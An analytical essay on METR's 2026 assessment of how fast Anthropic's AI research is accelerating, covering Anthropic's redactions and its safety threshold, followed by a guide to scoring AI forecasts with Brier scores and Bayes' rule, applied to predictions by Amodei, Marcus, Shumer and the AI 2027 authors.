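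METR published its results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on interviews and confidential data, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

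The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 describes the uncertainty under one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the method. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR's more cautious verbal range, which starts at 1.3, is therefore a better summary than the interval.

METR's estimate is also higher than the acceleration of 1.7 given in the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training ended between July and October. Thezvi concedes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he argues that this reading no longer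 works once the internal models are included.

Including unreleased models can also exaggerate a speed-up if the analyst dates them differently from older ones. Suppose the analyst dates last year's models by their release, but this year's by the end of training, three months before release. Fifteen months of progress would then appear to have happened in 12, making progress look 25 percent faster. An error of that size could explain the difference between 1.7 and 1.9, but not most of the acceleration.

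### One company or the whole field

Bot Mutiny reports that the speed-up ratio was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Epoch AI's public scores show a similar ratio of 1.3, but there were too few scores to establish even that increase.

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make its recent rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump that came with Mythos Preview, raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with independent tests. Testing the models on tasks that no company had seen would help decide between these explanations.

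Anthropic may also have been catching up. On Epoch AI's scale, Opus 4.5 was below the trend for all companies' best models in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 was back on it in June 2026. Anthropic gained 12.5 points in those 197 days, a rate of 23 a year, while the trend rose by 14 a year. This rough calculation uses only two models and is not METR's. A comparison that starts in late 2025 starts from a low point for the company, and gains from catching up end once the gap has closed. However, including the newest unreleased models raised METR's estimate, which suggests that the fast pace continued after June.

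Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that an intelligence explosion is happening at all. In September he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, although the general indices kept rising. This is a fair reason not to treat AECI as a measure of research ability. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR itself says the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. METR could be right about benchmark scores even if progress on messier work has been much slower.

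### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Computing power was the obvious alternative explanation for the speed-up. The analysis of Mythos Preview cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier, larger than the Opus models. If the jump came from training a much bigger model, it might be temporary. METR had Anthropic's figures on training compute and says it is "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic may well have used more compute than the year before, but its compute was also growing when progress was slower, so only faster growth, or a better return on the same growth, could explain faster progress.

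Even without help from AI, a laboratory can speed up its progress by running more experiments, hiring better people, buying better training data or finding an unusually good method. METR guesses that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from AI, with substantial uncertainty, and that other causes played a large role in late 2025. The guess therefore gives limited support to the claim that the models of that winter immediately began to speed up their own development.

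An 80 percent share also means that AI alone has less than doubled the pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI the pace would have been 1.18, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18). By Greenblatt's formula, that would require researchers to be about 2.4 times as productive, close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5. The agreement is encouraging because one estimate starts from benchmark scores and the other from lines of code. But both make the same assumption about how labour and computing combine, and they cover slightly different months.

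Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to the Indian Express. This was twice the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the 12-fold gain applied to all their work, research would be nearly four times as fast by the same formula, about twice the speedup the benchmarks show. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person doesn't necessarily mean an equal gain for the company. METR's early 2025 trial is another reason for doubt, since developers in it felt faster while AI slowed them down.

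Similar doubts arose in the spring, when Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a way to make such a claim precise. Suppose Anthropic had to choose between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour without AI. If the gain were truly fourfold, the company would be indifferent between the two. Redwood's analysis called a gain that large very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, another outside analysis from the same period, estimated that research engineering was 1.4 times as fast with AI at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast a few months later.

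An experiment would be better than any of these estimates. A company could randomly assign research projects to teams with the newest model and teams limited to last year's, then compare how long they take to reach the same result. This would slow a laboratory down while it is competing with others, and METR's second trial showed how strongly people resist working without AI. But restricting a few teams to an older model for some weeks would be much less disruptive than taking AI away.

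### Anthropic's redactions

According to thezvi, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material.

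Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day of publication in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

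His argument is reasonable for evidence about training methods, but it also covers evidence that readers would need to judge the 80 percent figure. Thezvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. It may be, but METR says much of the hidden evidence can be interpreted in several ways, and Chan and Huamani mention disagreement within its team. Readers who haven't seen the evidence should not count it as extra support beyond METR's stated conclusions.

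Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to sell shares and investors like fast progress. But its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down, so a finding that Anthropic had doubled its own pace was awkward for him. Because these motives conflict, it is hard to guess how they affected the redactions.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and the company has judged its progress by whether AI has doubled the pace. In April 2026 it wrote that Mythos Preview was "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI. In August, as Benzinga (2026) reports, the company said in its public risk report that research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast. It was less sure of this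 than before, because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests.

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers a poor idea of how close the company was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). According to Thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up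 of at least 1.5, which left open whether it exceeded 2.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. The report concluded that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed, mainly because of evidence that had appeared since, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had considered full automation but overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. In an updated review, METR added that the report relied substantially on evidence that outsiders couldn't see.

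By November the disagreement had moved from the argument to whether the threshold had been crossed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seems to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

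The claim is hard to test partly because "twice as fast" can refer to the pace of progress or to AI's contribution to it. METR's central estimates are about 1.9 for the pace and about 1.6 for AI's contribution. Anthropic's wording in April required that AI cause the doubling, so METR's central estimates fall short, but they are uncertain enough that AI's contribution could still be above two. For instance, if the pace had tripled and 80 percent of the rise came from AI, AI's contribution would be a factor of 2.1.

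The baseline also has to stay fixed. Suppose a laboratory makes 10 points of progress in the first year, 15 in the second and 22.5 in the third. Progress in the third year is 2.25 times as fast as in the first. But if the laboratory compares each year with the one before, it reports a factor of 1.5 every time, and it could keep accelerating at this rate for a decade without reaching a threshold of 2.

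Asking staff how much faster they work with AI does not solve this problem, because people who have used agents for a year may no longer know how long the work would take by hand. METR's fixed period, March 2024 to October 2025, is a better baseline, but researchers already had some help from AI then, so the comparison misses part of AI's total effect. On the other hand, METR said that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae, which would exaggerate the acceleration since then.

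### What AI does without people

METR's findings don't support the idea that Claude improves itself without people. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

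Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, shows how work is divided between people and AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution to use with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a brief request while a person supervises. In August, Claude worked at AL4 on 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none reached AL5.

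The 26 percent can't be converted directly into a speed-up. If that part of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Help with the other tasks could add much more. Anthropic calculates the index by having its own models rate internal messages and documents, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work. Having outside researchers rate a sample by hand would show how serious that risk is.

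Thezvi quotes Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automate it by the end of that year. The two published values for the share at AL4 are consistent with very different forecasts. The share will reach 51 percent in February 2027 if it keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, or about 92 percent if it follows an S-curve through the same two points. We can't tell from either forecast when anything will reach AL5, because people may keep the decisions that are hardest to hand over.

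In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to independent research. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers they produced. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave a similar result. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. But the result fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* suggests that models have since become much better at choosing experiments, though only on problems that people had already defined.

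Even if agents learned to do all of this alone, progress might not keep accelerating. METR describes a paper, which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced in July, that models whether the feedback from better AI to faster research could sustain itself. That depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each generation of models makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next generation needs 1.2 times as much research as the last, it will arrive in 80 percent of the time, and progress will speed up. If it needs twice as much, it will take a third longer, even though AI is doing more of the work. METR's doubling therefore shows that the pace rose, but the acceleration may not sustain itself.

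Limited computing power could also constrain the feedback. By Greenblatt's formula, a laboratory would need researchers about 12 times as productive to quadruple its pace through better AI labour alone, because they would be competing for the same processors. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in computing, data or methods over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view had changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail.

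## Judging the confidence of forecasts in popular writing

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They work with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates its own development. Their forecast appeared five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic. Other warnings that month were vaguer. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, says there is a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody will overthrow the government.

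Popular writing about AI uses dates, percentages and extrapolated trends, which make its claims sound precise. But a date without a probability could be the most likely year or only the earliest possible one, and a "reasonable chance" could mean 5 percent or 40 percent. To score a forecast, readers need a deadline, a probability and a resolution rule, which states what observation will decide whether the forecast came true. To judge how far to trust the forecaster, they also need to see the forecaster's earlier forecasts, including the failures.

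Writers have little incentive to provide any of this. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu quotes the programmer Michał Zalewski, who thinks the surest way to win a following is to take strong positions that "leave no room for doubt".

### Rewriting predictions so that they can fail

Shumer tells his readers that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, they can be "almost certain" that in six months it will do the task nearly perfectly. This already has a deadline and something close to a probability, so it needs only a resolution rule. One version, with invented thresholds, would be:

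*Take 100 office tasks that the best model of 11 February 2026 completes in about half of its attempts. On 11 August 2026, the best model then available completes them in at least 95 percent of its attempts. Probability: 95 percent.*

Rewritten like this, the prediction looks too bold even on the trend Shumer relies on. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every four months, which is faster than the long-run pace. If the error rate per step halves every four months, it falls by a factor of 2.8 in six months. AI that completed a task half the time would then complete it 78 percent of the time (0.5^(1/2.8)), which would be a large improvement but still far from perfect.

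Shumer also writes that the capability for massive disruption "could be here by the end of this year". Nothing that happens by December can refute this, because "could" allows for any outcome and a capability may exist without disrupting anything. A scorable version might give a 60 percent probability that, by 31 December 2026, an agent will complete at least half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a standard a client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5 percent in October 2025. If Shumer thinks half is too demanding, he would have to specify the share he had in mind.

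The most alarming forecast he cites is Amodei's prediction that AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The "one" makes it sound urgent, but the prediction can't fail until five years have passed. Amodei could fix this by giving a probability for each of several dates, such as 5 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2029 and 50 percent by 2031. A test could use payroll records, as *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* did, and count the prediction as correct only if employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the office jobs most exposed to AI falls by half relative to less exposed jobs. Without that comparison, an ordinary recession could make the prediction seem correct.

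Sceptics' predictions need the same treatment. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus predicted that agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". Whether this came true depends on what counts as a very narrow use case. If programming does, the agents of November 2025 don't count against him, however well they worked. He could have predicted that on 31 December 2025 no agent on sale would complete more than 20 percent of the Remote Labor Index, and separately that none would complete more than 70 percent of SWE-bench Verified. The first prediction would very probably have been true, given the October result, and the second would have been false.

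Marcus has made a much more precise prediction in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In December 2024 they listed ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. A panel of judges will decide, and a task counts only if AI can do it at a modest cost, roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work. The judges may disagree about what counts as "Nobel-calibre", but both men agreed on the procedure before knowing the result.

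Brundage puts up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so the bet is fair to him only if he thinks he has at least a 91 percent chance of winning (20,000/22,000). On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and collect scores, the 54 forecasters counted in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 percent chance of winning.

### Calibration and the Brier score

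Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the events to which they give an 80 percent chance come true. The Brier score measures how far a single forecast was from the result:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

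| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

*2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of the most famous open problems in mathematics) during 2025. None did, so his forecast has a squared error of 0.36. Had he said 90 percent, the error would have been 0.81, more than twice as large. If Brundage loses his bet, the squared error for his implied 91 percent will be 0.83.

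Because the Brier score squares each error, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 60 percent chance, someone who says so can expect an average score of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36). Someone who says 90 percent to sound more convincing can expect 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50 percent every time.

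By its own count, the annual *State of AI Report* made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025, of which 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. This isn't a bad record, since predictions that are sure to come true are not worth publishing. But a reader who had given each prediction a 90 percent chance would have an average Brier score of 0.34 on the 56 with a clear result, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50 percent chance.

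Stating probabilities in advance avoids that problem. In each of five areas, including video and mathematics, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives AI about an 80 percent chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance of managing a harder one. If those numbers are right, AI should manage around four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Ten forecasts are still too few to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, because even if the 80 percent estimates are right, AI would manage all five easier tasks about a third of the time (0.8^5).

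A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without knowing much about the subject. Somebody who gives a 50 percent chance to every event on a long list, half of which happen, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help readers tell which events are more likely.

### How far a viral essay should move a reader

Most readers can't score Shumer before deciding whether to believe him. They can ask how likely it was that somebody would write such an essay if its central claim were false. Bayes' rule turns the answer into a probability:

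P(change | essay) = P(essay | change) × P(change) / P(essay)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40 percent chance that AI agents have changed in kind. A viral essay saying so is 90 percent likely to appear that winter if they have, and still 75 percent likely if they haven't, because people made similar announcements about Auto-GPT, Devin and "the year of agents". The probability of seeing the essay is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.81, and the reader's new estimate is 0.36/0.81, or 44 percent. An essay with eighty million views has therefore raised the estimate by four points. If the essay was equally likely either way, the estimate should not change.

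These numbers are invented, but few plausible ones would make the essay strong evidence. Marcus's concession that something had changed is more informative because he is a critic. If he was 20 percent likely to concede this if it was true and 5 percent likely if it was false, the same reader's confidence should rise from 40 to 73 percent. For the same reason, Karpathy's change of mind is stronger evidence than Shumer's enthusiasm. Further essays by enthusiasts who have read the first one add very little evidence.

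The rule also applies to METR's report. Thezvi made only minor changes to his forecasts because he already expected METR to find a large acceleration, and he was surprised that others were surprised. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. The report should therefore change Greenblatt's forecasts much more than thezvi's, so a dramatic change of mind partly reflects what the person believed before.

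### Amodei's and Marcus's records

In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in "three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code or how to count it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interprets the prediction charitably as being about Anthropic's own merged code, excluding single-use scripts. It takes "three to six months" to mean about a 65 percent chance that this would happen within six months.

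Seven months after the prediction, Redwood estimated that AI was writing about 50 percent of Anthropic's code, though a few teams had reached 90 percent. If the prediction is given a probability of 65 percent and counted as a miss, its squared error is 0.42. Amodei nevertheless told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and added only when pressed that this applied to "many teams". Redwood expected the company to reach 90 percent 9 to 15 months after the prediction. Anthropic's figure for May 2026, 14 months after the prediction, was still "more than 80 percent".

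Amodei was still much closer than most people expected. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a writer who had marked the forecast's anniversary in his calendar, expecting to laugh, decided instead that Amodei was wrong mainly because he had put it too simply. A reader could fairly conclude that Amodei is good at seeing where programming is going but too optimistic about dates. That matters for his next forecast, made at Davos in January 2026, that AI might handle most or all of software engineering from start to finish in six to twelve months (Fortune, 2026). The twelve months end in January 2027. In August, Claude still led only 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development.

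The deadline for Anthropic's biggest forecast is close. Redwood Research notes that in March 2025 Anthropic told the US government it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

Unlike Amodei, Marcus sorts his predictions by confidence. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. If "high confidence" means 90 percent, he should have got about 15 right, so he was well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.06. But he graded himself, and many of the predictions were easy. Few people doubted that copyright lawsuits would continue or that AI would replace less than a tenth of the workforce. *2025 in AI predictions* independently confirms one of his more interesting predictions, that no system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet.

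His forecasts about money have been weak. He admits that he was "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024. He then predicted with medium confidence that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and October. For 2026 he predicts that people will look back on 2025 as the peak of the bubble, but he adds that valuations "may go up before they fall" and sets no deadline for the fall, so a rise can't prove him wrong.

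Ed Zitron, whom Luu calls the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen, has a much worse record, which shows that a sceptical tone does not make a forecast careful. In November 2024 Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company", but Meta's revenue grew by 22 percent the next year. Luu could not score most of the later Zitron predictions he found, because they were either impossible to refute or not yet due.

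### *AI 2027* and its authors' grades

*AI 2027* includes many numbers in its scenario so that it could be checked later. The check compares real progress on each quantity with the predicted progress. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario places 20 months after its start would happen after about 31 months.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that overall progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The group had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of the year, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

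The average depends on how they group the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Counting every prediction equally gives a pace of 75 percent. To their credit, they preferred to average by category so that computing didn't dominate, even though this lowered their own grade. They also found an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. Time horizons grew at 66 percent of the pace on that graph, but slightly faster than on a corrected version.

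Second Thoughts, a newsletter, objects that the 65 percent mostly reflects benchmarks and data centres. Progress in how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives the whole scenario, was only 17 percent of what was predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. Revenue is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the scenario's explosion comes from faster research, which customers' spending can't replace.

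In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised the grade to between 70 and 90 percent, and Kokotajlo used "about 75%" for his own forecast. Part of the increase may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping them makes sense for measuring the current pace, but the 65 and 75 percent figures are therefore not directly comparable.

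### How forecasts moved after the winter

During 2025, many forecasters moved their dates for powerful AI later. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded a video explaining why, and opinion had turned again by the time he published it. But it did not turn everywhere:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier median | Later median |
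|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 (around the start of 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Early 2032 (around the start of 2026) | Mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | April 2027 (August 2025) | August 2028 (July 2026) |

A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. After the winter in which programmers announced a turning point, the AI Futures authors moved their median to a date about a year and a half earlier, while the Metaculus median moved to a date 16 months later.

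Much of the Metaculus change is due to the passing of time. The median was 20 months away in August 2025 and 25 months away in July 2026. If an event has the same chance of happening every month, its median date moves a month later for every month in which it doesn't happen, which accounts for 11 months of the 16-month change.

The definitions explain more of the difference. The AI Futures Project says an automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Better coding agents bring that closer directly. Metaculus requires a single system to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, solve language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam with little practice material and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Somebody also has to run these tests. Agents could do most of the world's programming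 without bringing the date Metaculus is forecasting any nearer.

Kokotajlo of AI Futures also cut the 80 percent time horizon he assumed an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated pace. So up to a third of the 18-month shift in his forecast came from lowering this requirement, and the rest from expecting agents to meet it faster.

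Expert panels give much later dates. In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions) expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding, because the AI has to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

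The institute warns that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but a panel could be too pessimistic about benchmarks and still be right about how long AI will take to match people in every office job. Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress too. In a survey for 2025 that the AI Futures Project cites, participants expected a top score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual top score was 81 percent. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two.

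### After METR's report

METR's November findings led the AI Futures authors to move their forecast dates earlier again. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. This milestone is harder to reach than an automated coder, because a company must prefer having AI researchers alone to having the best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all office work by the end of 2027.

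The case for the date includes several extrapolations, most of which point to the second half of 2027, with one as late as mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely on the same year of unusually fast progress, and two of them use Anthropic's own ratings or surveys of its staff. If that year was an exception, all the extrapolations will be wrong.

The forecasters are open about how badly the news fits their earlier model. They calculate that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, slightly more than the 1.6 that METR's unrounded estimate implies. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave this less than a 4 percent chance. If the estimate is right, that forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92.

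But the estimate may be wrong, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. If someone really believed the 4 percent, and thought METR ten times as likely to report such a result if it was true as if it was false, then by Bayes' rule they should now put it at 29 percent. The forecasters mostly conclude that their model was wrong, which is reasonable for a model with so many guessed parameters. They haven't been able to establish why it was wrong, which is a reason to trust its new dates less as well.

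In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says he thinks the curves themselves mislead, and compares them with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the length of real tasks that agents completed at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. This is evidence against extending a benchmark curve to predict when office work will end, but not against METR's result for Anthropic.

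Since August, the AI Futures forecasts have also been conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. If companies or governments do slow it down in 2027 and no superhuman researcher appears, nobody can score the forecast. A reader who wants to know what will actually happen has to combine the forecast with an estimate of how likely a slowdown is. Automated forecasters may eventually help with such questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that about a year ago they did significantly worse on conditional ones.

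Thezvi, who is not complacent about AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. If he means 40 and Lifland means 60, one of them will get a Brier score of 0.36 and the other 0.16, which is too small a difference to show who forecasts better. People may also disagree about the outcome. No company is likely to have to choose between firing all its researchers and giving up AI, so somebody will have to judge what it would have chosen.
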